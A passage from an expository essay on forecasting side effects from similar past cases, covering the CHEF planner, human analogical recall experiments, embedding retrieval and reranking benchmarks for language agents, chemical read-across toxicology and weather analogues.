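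- *Shrimp.* CHEF had learned that stir-fried fish tastes of iodine unless the cook marinates it in rice wine. It correctly expected the same problem with shrimp and retrieved the fish recipe. It then added a step to shell the shrimp after the marinade, when they were too slippery to handle.
- *Chocolate soufflé.* The only soufflé recipe CHEF had to work from was the strawberry one. The extra egg white that had balanced the fruit's liquid made the chocolate soufflé dry.
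- *Fish with peanuts.* CHEF added salt to bring out the taste of the nuts, which also brought back the taste of iodine. It added more rice wine to hide the iodine, and the liquid ruined the texture of the fish. A second repair replaced some of the wine with ginger.

In each example, a plan that was safe for one dish had a new side effect in another. An agent that reuses a repaired plan to avoid a known failure still has to check what the repair does in the new setting.

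The eight failures in 20 do not show how often such a program would fail in practice, nor do the ten successes in ten show how reliable its warnings are. Hammond chose some requests because they would cause trouble and others to test what CHEF had learned from it, and he left out minor variations. The same project also supplied the starting recipes, the rules and the simulator used to judge the results. Hammond acknowledged the reliance on a simulator, writing that the recipes had passed the test of "a machine's hallucination of the world".

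### Adapting when no stored case is close

CHEF's substitutions worked partly because each request was fairly close to a stored recipe. More distant requests need more adaptation, which can take more computation than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler proved this for planners that keep as much of the old plan as possible, as Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann (2006) discuss in *Case-based planning*. Later work showed that the proof does not cover planners that replay the reasoning behind an old plan, and in experiments those planners were faster than ones that planned from scratch.

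Ye (2022), in the thesis *Robust Adaptation, Machine Learning Driven Adaptation, and Their Implications in Case-Based Reasoning*, supervised by Leake, tested accuracy, which is separate from speed. The task was to predict the prices of 193 cars. To imitate a novel query, Ye removed up to 150 of the cars most similar to the one being priced, so the program had to start from a less similar case.

The program learned its adaptation rules by comparing pairs of cars. For example, if two cars differed by 20 horsepower and $1,500, the program could form a rule that added $1,500 for a similar difference in power. It could apply one rule to the retrieved car or up to nine in sequence, with each rule bringing the car's description closer to the target.

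When the rules recorded every difference between the two cars, chains gave lower errors than single steps, and their errors grew more slowly as Ye removed more neighbours. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Ye had removed more than 75 neighbours, when the query was most novel.

Chains also depended on good rules. When each rule recorded only half of the differences, more rules applied at each step and the average chain grew from 2.5 steps to 7.3. Errors accumulated, and a single step did better than a chain.

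One remedy was to replace the program's invented intermediate car with a similar real one after three steps, then continue from the real car's actual price. Ye found that this substantially reduced errors. An agent predicting side effects might similarly check each step of a long inference against a recorded outcome, if it has a record near that step.

Ye also tried discarding the least reliable fifth of a set of 300 rules. With 75 neighbours removed, this reduced the average error from 37% of the price to 27% or 30%, depending on how Ye measured reliability. This result probably overstates what an agent could achieve with a novel action, because Ye judged the rules on the full set of cars, before removing the neighbours.

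Ye also trained neural networks to adapt retrieved answers. They seemed most useful when queries were novel enough to need adaptation "and yet not too novel". Adaptation sometimes made a good retrieved answer worse, because the program had learned retrieval and adaptation separately and retrieved cases that its adaptation method handled badly. Ye concluded that beating an ordinary neural network would probably require symbolic knowledge, the kind that CHEF's programmer wrote by hand.

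Even the most isolated car in these tests belonged to the same market as the others, so horsepower and size affected its price in much the same way. The experiments therefore tested predictions from sparse cases and provide little evidence about new mechanisms. A car whose price depended on something absent from every other record, such as a famous previous owner, would have been a closer parallel to the database password.

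### Which cases a program can afford to lose

A large case base is slow to search, so designers often delete cases. In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) asked how to do this without making some problems unsolvable. They defined a case's coverage as the set of problems that the program can solve by adapting that case. A case is auxiliary if another case covers everything it covers and more. Pivotal cases, which no other stored case can replace, tend to be outliers.

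A common policy at the time was to delete the cases with the lowest utility, defined as

utility = frequency of use × average saving − cost of matching

For an office agent, the stored case of the supplier deletion might be relevant to one request in 1,000. If the case saves ten minutes of work each time it is relevant and takes one second to match against each request, its utility is 0.001 × 600 − 1 = −0.4 seconds per request, and the agent deletes the case. The agent would then lose its only record of how deleting one entry can destroy another team's data, because the formula counts the time a case saves but not the harm it prevents.

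Smyth and Keane tested the problem with a program that valued houses. Its 50 starting cases were enough to solve all 160 test problems. They then let it learn new cases but keep only 75. Deleting cases by utility reduced the share of problems it could solve to 80%, while deleting them at random reduced it to 86%. Deleting auxiliary cases first and pivotal cases last kept the share at 100%.

This result supports protecting unusual cases, which is useful for any agent that needs to remember rare accidents. It does not show that the program could handle unfamiliar houses, because the starting cases already covered every test problem.

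The method also can't reveal what a case base lacks. Nobody can list every problem a program might face, so Smyth and Keane assumed the stored cases were a fair sample of future problems, and warned that their policies would work less well if this was false. They then judged whether each case was pivotal by which other stored cases could solve its problem. Since every stored case can solve its own problem, the sample always appears fully covered. If an agent has only edited documents, the method won't show that its case base lacks a case for the password change.

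## Experiments on which cases people and machines recall

A stored case can help only if the agent recalls it when it is relevant. CHEF could recall relevant failures because it indexed each one by its cause, using rules its programmer had written. People and most software agents have no such index. For about fifty years, psychologists have studied which past cases people recall, and computer scientists have recently begun running similar tests on the search methods that agents use.

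### The radiation problem

The psychologist Karl Duncker studied how people solve problems using a puzzle about avoiding a side effect. A doctor wants to destroy a patient's stomach tumour but cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue around it, while weak rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they are strong only where they meet.

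Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a military story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress in the centre of a country. Many roads lead to it, but a large force on any of them would set off mines that would destroy the army and the nearby villages. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive at the same time.

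About 10% of people solve the radiation problem unaided, according to a summary by Gentner and colleagues. About 30% solve it after reading the story, and about 75% do if they are also told that the story may help. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) gives the last figure as 80% to 90%. In Gick and Holyoak's first experiment, the experimenters told every reader to use the story as a hint and reminded anyone who got stuck. All ten readers of the fortress story found the answer, while none of the ten people without a story did. Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

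The hint contains no information about rays or tumours. People who solve the problem only after hearing the hint must therefore have remembered the story well enough to use it, but had not realised that it was relevant.

Once people have the right story in mind, they can use it well even if it doesn't match the problem exactly. In the story the mines would destroy the army, while in the puzzle the rays do the destroying, but this difference did not stop any of the ten readers. People can also apply an unsuitable story. Gick and Holyoak gave another group a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. This group was the most likely to suggest cutting a path to the tumour, which breaks the rule against operating.

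### What comes to mind after a week

The fortress story differs from the puzzle in both setting and wording, so the experiment can't show which kind of similarity would have brought it to mind. In 1993, Gentner and colleagues varied the kinds of similarity separately. In their second experiment, 36 students read 32 short stories. A week later they read 20 new ones, each a counterpart to one of the originals, and wrote down any original that came to mind.

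In one original story, a hunter shoots featherless arrows at Karla, an old hawk, and misses. Karla offers the hunter some of her feathers, and the hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Each student read one of four counterparts to this story. All four shared its basic events, such as attacking and giving, but differed in whether the characters and the chain of causes were also similar.

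| What the counterpart shares with the original | The counterpart to Karla's story | Share of originals recalled | Soundness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and causes | A sportsman misses an eagle, receives feathers from her and promises peace | 56% | 4.41 |
| Causes only | A country's missiles miss its neighbour, which offers to sell it computers, and it promises peace | 12% | 4.16 |
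| Characters only | An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for peace, and he later shoots her with a bolt that carries them | 53% | 2.70 |
| Neither | A country sells its neighbour a computer in return for peace, and the neighbour later attacks with missiles guided by such computers | 9% | 2.58 |

The percentages and ratings are averages over all 20 sets of stories. A separate group of students rated soundness, meaning how well a reader could predict one story from the other. Similar characters raised recall from about one story in ten to more than half, while similar causes made no significant difference to recall. The soundness ratings depended on the causes and hardly at all on the characters. Across the 80 pairs of stories, there was almost no correlation between soundness and recall (0.008).

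People therefore tended to recall stories that they would have judged to be poor guides. A student who reads about the eagle's gift and remembers Karla might expect peace to follow, but the eagle's gift arms the attacker. Remembering the story of the country attacked with its own computers would lead the student to expect the attack, but the student is less likely to recall that story because it contains nothing similar to an eagle.

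Kristian Hammond, who wrote CHEF, suggested that characters might help recall only because they bring typical causes to mind. For example, two hostile countries suggest the usual causes of war. The researchers tested this with counterparts that shared characters but neither events nor causes. Students recalled the original in 17% of these cases, compared with 7% for counterparts that shared events and causes but not characters. They recalled it in 52% of cases when both characters and events matched, so events also help recall a great deal.

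Hammond and two colleagues also raised the possibility that the students had never taken in the causes. In a fourth experiment, students again read the originals, and a week later chose which of two new stories matched each one better. When both options had similar characters, 82% of choices went to the one with the right causes, so the students must have stored that information. When neither option had similar characters, 55% of choices were right, which is close to guessing, so stories that looked different did not help the students recall what they had stored.

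The recall rates vary a good deal, so the ranking of which similarities help most is more dependable than any single percentage. In the first experiment, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recalled 44% of the originals when the counterparts shared only events and causes. Similar causes did help, but similar characters helped more, raising recall to 78%.

### A quick search followed by a careful one

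Forbus and colleagues built a computer model, MAC/FAC (for "many are called but few are chosen"), to explain how people can be good at judging whether a past case matches a new one but bad at recalling matching cases. Comparing the causal structure of a new situation with everything in memory would take too much computation, so the model starts with a cruder search.

In this first stage, the program counts how often each concept appears in a description and ignores how the concepts are connected. To score a stored case, it multiplies each concept's count in that case by its count in the new case, then adds up the products. In the version that Gentner and colleagues describe, the program passes the highest-scoring case to the next stage, along with any others that score within 10% of it.

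In the second stage, the program matches the parts of the two descriptions. Each part can pair with only one other, and if two relations match, the things they relate must match too. Matches that form a connected system of causes score higher than the same number of isolated matches. If part of the old case has no counterpart in the new situation, the program proposes it as a guess about the new situation, and this guess can serve as a forecast.

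Suppose the office agent uses this method to predict the effects of merging two contacts, and has already worked out that the merge discards a record that has other records attached to it.

| Concept | Merge two contacts | Edit a contact | Delete a duplicate supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Address book | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Supplier | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Changes a record | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Discards a record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
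| Has other records attached | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The edited-contact case scores (2 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 4, and the deleted-supplier case scores 1 + 1 = 2. Only cases that score at least 3.6 go on to the second stage, so the supplier case drops out. If the second stage had received it, it could have matched the deleted contact with the deleted supplier, and the calls with the orders, and then predicted that the calls would disappear too.

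When the researchers ran the model on nine of the 1993 story sets, it recalled the different kinds of match in the same order of frequency as people had. This is modest support, because they designed the model to reproduce the pattern and encoded the stories by hand. But the limitation in the example holds for any two-stage search, including those that software agents use, because the second stage can only choose among the cases that the first stage passes on.

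### When people recall deeper matches

Experts seem to do better, but mainly in the second stage. Laura Novick showed mathematicians of different skill levels a misleading problem that looked like the one they would later have to solve, and a useful one that looked different. Gentner and colleagues report that both experts and novices often recalled the misleading problem first, but experts rejected it more quickly.

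Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar questioned the laboratory method. They found that people who produce their own analogies often choose ones with a deep similarity and little surface resemblance. People may also recall more from their own lives than from a booklet of 32 meaningless stories. But someone who produces an analogy may have invented it, and the experimenter can't know which better-looking matches were also in memory. *A new experimental paradigm for an old problem* describes a study that combined the two methods to distinguish recalled cases from invented ones. People recalled surface matches far more often than distant analogies.

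The dispute continues. *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2020) reports three story-recall experiments in which structure influenced recall more than surface similarity did. The older results may have arisen because the surface matches accidentally shared some structure with the originals. *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches* (Minervino) removed that overlap. Stories with similar characters and events were still recalled better than distant analogies, but stories that shared only characters no longer were. This fits the large effect of shared events found in 1993, although shared characters alone also gave a small advantage then.

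Raynal and Sander's later review of about 100 studies may explain some of the disagreement. According to the University of Geneva's *Content or form?* (2025), they concluded that people recall cases with a similar structure when they can place a situation in a familiar category, and cases with similar surface details when they can't. For example, when a friend turns down dinner because of another appointment, you may remember the time you blamed a sore knee to get out of training, because "excuse" is a familiar category. A database administrator may have a familiar category for deleting something that other records depend on, and so would easily recall the supplier case. An office worker without that category would be more likely to recall other work on contacts.

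People can also form such a category when they need it. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, gave 124 management consultants two accounts of negotiations. In both, the parties disagreed about the future and settled by making the terms depend on what happened. Half the consultants compared the two accounts, and the others studied them one at a time. The researchers then asked for an example of the same principle, preferably from the consultants' own experience. Of those who had compared the accounts, 63% gave an example with the same structure but different surface details, against 42% of the others.

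The consultants might have made up some of their examples, so a fourth experiment controlled which cases people had in memory. Students read seven negotiations, one of which used the principle. Half an hour later they saw two more that used it, and had to recall which of the original seven matched best. Comparing the two new negotiations raised correct recall from 6% to 27% and reduced recall of lookalikes from 78% to 30%.

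One explanation, based on the model, is that comparing two cases highlights what they share and drops the names and settings that differ. If the agent removes "contact" and "address book" from its description of the merge, the edited-contact case scores 1 and the deleted-supplier case scores 2, so the agent now recalls the supplier case.

Even so, almost three quarters of the students who made the comparison failed to recall the right case. People also rarely compare cases unless asked. Of the consultants who studied the accounts separately, only 17% linked them, although the two were on consecutive pages.

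A fifth experiment used the radiation problem again. Of the students who considered it together with a similar problem about fighting a fire, 31% solved it, compared with 5% of those who took the problems one by one. This is weaker evidence about recall, because the experimenters also told the first group that one strategy would solve both problems. About the same share of each group, 18% and 14%, said the fortress story had come to mind.

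### Household tasks with unfamiliar objects

Many software agents search their past cases with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with related meanings usually get similar lists. The agent converts the description of its new task the same way, then retrieves the cases whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to the new one, which means they point in the most similar direction.

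Researchers often test this kind of search with records from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. Its six types of task are moving an object, moving two objects, examining something under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. A record of one attempt, called a trajectory, lists what the agent saw and did at each step. Cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet follows the same procedure as cleaning a salt shaker and putting it in a drawer, so a good search should find the record of one when the agent has to do the other.

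Kohar and Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, tested six search methods on 78 stored trajectories, using 18 tasks with objects that appeared in those trajectories and 18 with objects that did not. The table gives results for four of the methods. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant trajectories are ranked near the top.

| What the search compares | Familiar objects | Unfamiliar objects | Relative drop |
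|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the full description plus a summary | 0.844 | 0.592 | 29.9% |
| Words, by a standard keyword formula | 0.815 | 0.469 | 42.5% |
| Embeddings of the actions alone | 0.756 | 0.488 | 35.5% |
| Embeddings of an object-free summary | 0.754 | 0.671 | 11.0% |

The language model GPT-5 wrote the summaries, replacing particular objects with general terms, as in "locate heating appliance → heat item". Of the six methods, the one using these summaries scored lowest on familiar objects and highest on unfamiliar ones. The result resembles the effect of comparison in people, although here GPT-5 removed the details that prompt recall of superficially similar cases from the stored cases rather than from the description of the new situation.

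Part of the overall drop may have occurred because the unfamiliar tasks had fewer relevant trajectories in the collection. They had between 2 and 15, and the familiar tasks consistently had more. The comparison between methods is fairer, since all six were tested on the same tasks, but GPT-5 also judged which trajectories were relevant. Its judgments agreed with human ones only a little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.178, where 1 is perfect agreement.

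Kohar and Krishnan trace much of the trouble to their embedding model, which produces a list of numbers for each fragment of text and averages the lists. An average does not depend on order, so "back up the files, then delete them" and "delete the files, then back them up" would come out almost the same. The model does record some information about position before it averages, but averaging loses much of it.

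Summaries that leave out objects can hide differences in side effects. Microwaving soup and microwaving a sealed tin both become "heat item", although only the tin is likely to explode. The benchmark counts two trajectories as relevant to each other if they follow similar procedures, even if the objects differ. To predict damage, an agent has to keep the object features that can cause it, such as being sealed, and drop the rest.

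### When wording and structure disagree

In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) repeated the household test with newer embedding models and without an AI judge. They labelled all 336 trajectories in a larger collection by task type to calculate exactly how often a random choice would be right. They then ran 118 tasks and checked the first trajectory each search returned.

| What counts as a correct first result | Random choice | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | gemini-embedding-001 | MiniLM |
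|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task type, any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same task type, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same task type, different object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

The receptacle is where the object ends up, such as a drawer. When neither the object nor the receptacle may match, the best model's accuracy falls from 75.4% to 11.0%, below the 14.1% expected from random choice.

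The scores drop only because the definition of a correct answer changes, since the search returned the same trajectories in every row. In 75.4% of the tasks, the best model's first result followed the right procedure, and most of those results also shared the object or the receptacle. An agent that has to clean an apple loses nothing by recalling the last time it cleaned an apple, but under the strictest definition this is a mistake. The scores show that the search strongly favours matching words. They don't measure how well it would do without the lookalikes, which would have required removing them from the collection.

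Rashid and Kellis take the scores below chance as a sign that the ranking is biased against matches with different objects. The evidence is weak for the best model, whose 11.0% amounts to 13 correct results. Random choice would average about 17, and luck could easily explain the difference. Luck is a less likely explanation for the 8 correct results from MiniLM, the oldest and smallest of the three models.

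Their other test does include cases where matching by wording leads to a wrong answer. Given a competition mathematics problem, the search has to find a reworded version of it among 117,088 problems. The collection also contains decoys that keep the wording but change the mathematics. One decoy differed from the original only in the direction of an inequality. It ranked first with a similarity of 0.860, while the true equivalent, which had different variable names, ranked fourth with 0.821.

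With light rewording, the two embedding models put the right problem first in 12.2% and 8.6% of 500 searches, though it was in the top ten more than 95% of the time. With heavy rewording, neither model ever put it first, but it was in the top ten in 55.4% of searches with one model and 21.0% with the other.

The benchmark includes a deliberate trap for every query, so a score of 0.0% does not mean that embedding search is useless in general. But an office contains similar accidental traps, such as the nearly identical records of saving a draft and sending it.

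Matching on wording can also help. Rashid and Kellis reordered each list of ten results by a crude measure of shared words. This improved the rankings in the household test, closing 26% to 36% of the gap between the original ranking and the best possible one. Household instructions usually name the procedure with a verb such as "heat" or "clean", so instructions that share a verb often share a structure too. The reordering made the rankings worse in lightly reworded mathematics, where the decoys share words with the query.

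### Asking a language model to choose

A common remedy is reranking, in which a language model reads the first few results and picks the best. This is the same division of labour as in MAC/FAC, with a quick search followed by a slower comparison. Rashid and Kellis tried three fairly small models as rerankers, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave each of them the top ten results. They measured success as the share of the recoverable gap that reranking closed:

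share closed = (first-place accuracy after − before) / (top-ten accuracy − first-place accuracy before)

In the household test, where a correct result had to involve a different object, the rerankers closed 43% to 76% of the gap. In mathematics they closed 5% to 63%. Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved the best result with light rewording, raising first-place accuracy from 8.6% to about 63%. With heavy rewording, the best combination raised it from zero to about 25%. In nearly 60% of the searches that still failed, no reranker could have succeeded, because the right problem was not among the ten it was given to rank.

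No reranker was best on every test. Claude Haiku 4.5 led by a wide margin on lightly reworded mathematics problems but came last on heavily reworded ones, while GLM-5.2 was weak on light rewording but led in the household test. Some of the success in mathematics may also come from memory of famous problems. One reranker's accuracy was 19.8 percentage points higher on problems from well-known competitions than on the rest, though the other such comparisons were inconclusive.

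The instructions gave the rerankers a good deal of help. In the household test, the prompt included instructions to ignore the objects and a list of procedures to look for, such as cleaning something and then placing it. In effect, the researchers supplied the kind of familiar category that helps people recall deeper matches. Using this method for side effects would require someone to specify in the prompt which relations matter, for example that one record is attached to another. This is easier than writing CHEF's rules, since a sentence of plain English is enough, but it takes the same kind of knowledge.

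Finding the right case does not guarantee a better answer. Rashid and Kellis gave a language model 210 mathematics problems, sometimes with a solved equivalent problem and sometimes with a misleading lookalike. With the solved problem, the model corrected 10 answers that had been wrong but got 13 wrong that had been right, a net loss of three. The lookalike produced the same net loss. This seems to be mainly because the model needed little help. It was right on at least 97% of the problems it could finish within the length limit, and most of its other failures were answers cut off by that limit.

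### Applying an analogy once it is found

People generally find it easy to apply a relation once they have it, as the hint in the radiation problem shows. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) similarly note that a test that supplies both halves of an analogy, or a list of answers to choose from, doesn't require a language model to retrieve the match, so it can't show whether the model would have found it by itself.

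Some language models have trouble even then. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models to complete analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ...", and kept only those where the model could name both authors when asked directly. They then looked inside the models to see why some answers were wrong. In some failures, the model had not represented the relation "author of". In others, it had represented the relation but did not apply it to the new book. When the researchers replaced the first pair with one from a question the model had answered correctly, the model's behaviour changed in at most 38.4% of the failures.

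Language models show a similar weakness with stories. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which they did well when wording and structure agreed, but struggled when an analogy was not apparent on the surface. Both sets of results come from models that are now old, and the ones Lee and colleagues studied were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do much better. The reranking results suggest this, since fairly cheap models often picked the right procedure from ten candidates when told in the prompt what to look for.

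### Recall when no relevant case exists

In the controlled experiments on recall, a relevant case was always available. The students had read the fortress story or the one about Karla, and the machine collections contained trajectories with the right procedure or a problem with the right mathematics. The novelty was mostly of the first kind, a new combination, where a familiar procedure or chain of causes appears with new objects. When people or programs failed, it was because they did not recall the relevant case. An agent that fails this way can improve by searching better, for instance by describing its situation without the incidental details.

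These experiments did not test a changed world, because heating an apple in ALFWorld has the same effect in every trajectory. They also did not test a new mechanism, for which no past case would be relevant. An agent about to change a database password for the first time would need its search to return nothing, or at least to show that the best match was poor.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this would go badly. Rashid and Kellis told the rerankers that exactly one of the ten candidates was right. The intended problem was missing from the list 79% of the time for heavily reworded mathematics with the weaker of the two searches, but the rerankers still had to answer with a number from 1 to 10. "None of these" was not an option, so the results can't show whether the rerankers would have used it correctly.

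In the 2009 study, 11% of the consultants wrote that they could not think of a good match. But among the students who studied the new negotiations one at a time, 78% gave a lookalike when the experimenters asked for the best match.

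## Analogy-based forecasts checked against outcomes

Researchers in toxicology, meteorology and conflict studies have compared forecasts based on similar past cases with recorded outcomes. Toxicology is the most relevant of the three to side effects, because people rarely use a chemical for the poisoning or irritation it causes.

### Judging a chemical by its relatives

Companies that sell chemicals in the European Union must register them and report their hazards. To avoid testing every substance on animals, many use read-across, which predicts a substance's harms from tests on one or a few similar substances. An expert usually chooses the comparison substances and argues that they are similar enough, which makes it hard to measure how often the method is right.

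In 2018, Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues, in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)*, automated the method and scored it on tens of thousands of chemicals. Their program describes each molecule by 881 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a certain number of rings, and compares two molecules by a simple ratio:

similarity = features both molecules have / features either molecule has

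If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5.

The simple version of the program finds the most similar chemical known to be harmful and the most similar one known to be harmless, and turns the two similarities into a probability of harm. It makes no prediction for a chemical if neither match is close enough. A fuller version, called data fusion, makes a prediction for every chemical. It searches for similar chemicals across 74 hazards and related labels at once, and adds what is already known about the chemical itself. If no similar chemical has been tested on eyes, for example, results from skin tests can partly substitute.

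The researchers compared both versions with animal tests. Companies had often tested the same chemical more than once, so the researchers could measure how well one animal test predicts the next. Two chemicals had gone through the rabbit eye test more than 90 times each. In the table, the first number in each pair is sensitivity, the percentage of harmful chemicals identified as harmful. The second is specificity, the percentage of harmless chemicals identified as harmless.

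| Type of harm | Repeat animal test | Simple version | Chemicals the simple version covered | Data fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by mouth | 87 / 97 | 80 / 64 | 87% | 94 / 86 |
| Poisoning through the skin | 65 / 91 | 80 / 69 | 73% | 89 / 94 |
| Damage to the skin | 68 / 83 | 80 / 51 | 75% | 98 / 75 |
| Damage to the eyes | 75 / 92 | 81 / 51 | 88% | 99 / 70 |

*Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, a later summary of the project, gives averages for the six most common tests. Data fusion reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 87%, compared with 81% for repeating the animal test. Data fusion identified 89% of harmful chemicals, while a repeat animal test identified 69%.

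The program catches more harmful chemicals, but for three of the four harms in the table it also raises more false alarms. In the EU's registration data, typically fewer than a fifth of chemicals have any given hazard. If 200 of 1,000 chemicals damage the eyes, data fusion would catch 198 of them and wrongly flag 240 of the other 800, so more than half of its warnings would be false. A regulator might accept that, but if an office agent stopped for confirmation this often, its users would probably get annoyed and approve everything.

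### Doubts about the comparison

Alves and colleagues criticized the 2018 paper in a letter to the same journal the following year. The RASAR team replied that the critics had missed how its use of big data and artificial intelligence differed from traditional statistical models of toxicity. Even if the team is right, the published design gives several reasons to doubt that the program would do as well on a new chemical.

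The program was scored against regulatory classifications. These draw on animal tests, but also on earlier read-across and other statistical models, so the score partly reflects how well the program reproduced predictions made by similar methods. The comparison with repeat animal tests is also uneven. A repeat test has to match a single earlier test, which may itself have been wrong, while the program has to match a classification that may combine several sources of evidence.

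Data fusion also uses the chemical's own record. When it predicts eye damage, its inputs may include the fact that the same chemical burns skin. The researchers hid labels that by definition implied the answer, but an untested chemical would have no record to use. The simple version is therefore a better guide to how well prediction from similar chemicals alone works, and it wrongly flagged about half of the chemicals that don't harm the eyes.

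The researchers tested data fusion by removing a random fifth of the chemicals and predicting them from the rest. Most chemicals have close relatives, and a random split usually leaves some of those relatives in place. Removing whole families of chemicals would be a harder test. Without such a test, the scores show how well the program fills gaps among well-studied kinds of chemicals, but they are little evidence of how well it predicts other kinds.

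Outsiders could not easily run that test. The Food Packaging Forum reported that the team offered to share its database and models with "collaborators" who asked. Mike Rasenberg of the European Chemicals Agency called the paper a good initiative but added that "we can't yet do all toxicology with a computer".

### Activity cliffs and the right to refuse

Sodium acetate is a food additive. Replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with fluorine produces sodium fluoroacetate, a rat poison. The body converts this poison into a compound that blocks the process cells use to produce energy. Chemists call a pair like this an activity cliff because a small change in structure causes a large change in effect.

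Activity cliffs violate the distance bound's assumption that harm changes only gradually with distance. The program cannot detect some cliffs at any similarity threshold. For example, penicillamine has two mirror-image forms, one a medicine and the other toxic, but a two-dimensional description like the program's gives both the same features, so their similarity is 1.

Toxicologists try to limit errors by defining an applicability domain, the set of chemicals for which a model should be used. The simplest rule requires at least one tested chemical whose similarity to the new one exceeds a set minimum. Luechtefeld and colleagues had earlier used the most similar tested chemical to predict whether a new one would cause skin allergies, with balanced accuracies of 80% to 92% when they imposed such a minimum. Lowering the minimum let the method cover more chemicals but made it less accurate. This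 is direct evidence that, on average, predictions get worse as the nearest case becomes less similar.

A rule against predicting for chemicals without close relatives excludes fewer chemicals than the mathematics of coverage might suggest. Luechtefeld and colleagues found that 1,387 chemicals with official hazard classifications could provide relatives at least 70% similar for a set of 33,000 commercial chemicals, more than 20 times as many. Commercial chemicals evidently cluster in families, much as routine office actions do. But the rule excludes only remote chemicals, and activity cliffs occur between close relatives. It therefore helps when data are sparse, but not when a familiar-looking molecule acts on the body in an unfamiliar way.

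Data fusion had no such rule in 2018. Its results table lists an applicability domain of 100%, which means that the program made a prediction however little a chemical resembled the known ones, so the figure isn't necessarily a strength. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a later version of the software handles applicability domains more explicitly.

Newer work on read-across also tries to measure similarity better. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* (2025) reports that chemicals grouped by what they do in laboratory tests, for example which genes they switch on, often agree more reliably in their toxicity than chemicals grouped by structure alone. This is again the difference between surface and relational similarity. Sodium acetate and sodium fluoroacetate have similar structures, but a test on living cells could distinguish them. This approach requires an experiment on the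 new substance, and so a safe place to run it. An office agent could similarly test merging two contacts in a copy of the address book.

More complex models don't always need similarity. *Computational methods for prediction of in vitro effects of new chemical structures* compared several approaches on data from a 2014 prediction contest. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was generally the most robust. Adding a similarity search improved predictions for one of the biological targets.

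### Waiting for the same weather twice

Chemists can often find a closely related chemical, but meteorologists have had much less success finding past weather that matches today's. A good match, called an analogue, would let them forecast tomorrow's weather by looking up what happened the day after.

*An Analytic Study of the Predictability* describes how, in 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of atmospheric data for closely matching states. He compared states at three pressure levels from the same time of year in different years. Among more than 400,000 pairs, none was a truly good match. Even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair. The differences in the closest pairs then grew by nearly 10% a day, which would double them in a little over a week.

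A longer record would not have helped much. In *Searching for analogs, how long must we wait?* (1994), Huug van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10^30 years for two weather patterns to match across a hemisphere to within measurement error, while the universe is about 10^10 years old. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* also cites his figure.

A simplified calculation shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the weather consists of *N* patterns that vary independently, and two randomly chosen days agree closely on any one of them with probability 1/10. They agree on all of them with probability (1/10)^N, so the average wait for a close match is 10^N days. That is 100 days for two patterns and 10^30 days for thirty. *The prediction of future from the past* derives the general version from Kac's lemma, which implies that the rarer a state is, the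 longer a system takes on average to return to it. The paper concludes that the number of independent ways a system can vary limits this kind of forecasting more than chaos does.

Forecasters can shorten the wait for a good analogue by matching the weather over a smaller area. In another paper, van den Dool made short forecasts for a single spot this way and usually found several good analogues. These forecasts were more accurate than assuming the weather would stay as it was. But matching a small area works only for a short time, because weather from outside it soon arrives.

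An agent faces a similar trade-off when it chooses past cases by comparing only the immediate setting of an action. Past edits to the address book may predict very well what a merge does there, but side effects such as the lost call history often start in a part of the system that the agent didn't compare.

Choosing what to match also caused trouble in forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* describes a forecast based on six past cases, whose outcomes differed widely. The main problem was the lack of close matches, but the selection criteria also left out relevant information. Even tiny differences in a fluid often grow quickly, too. If the six cases had been chosen with a more sophisticated method, their outcomes would have differed nearly as much.

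Van den Dool found that the spread among the forecasts from different analogues was an excellent predictor of forecast accuracy. Forecasts were more reliable when similar days had led to similar weather. A forecaster can measure this spread before the outcome is known, and so can an agent that retrieves several cases.

Modern weather forecasting still uses analogues, mostly to supplement physics-based models. A computer model calculates a forecast from the equations of the atmosphere. A second program then finds past days with similar forecasts from the same model and uses the weather observed on those days to correct the new forecast.

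### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Some of the best weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, instead of solving the equations of physics. They depend on past cases even though they don't look up individual ones, and researchers can control exactly which cases are in the training data.

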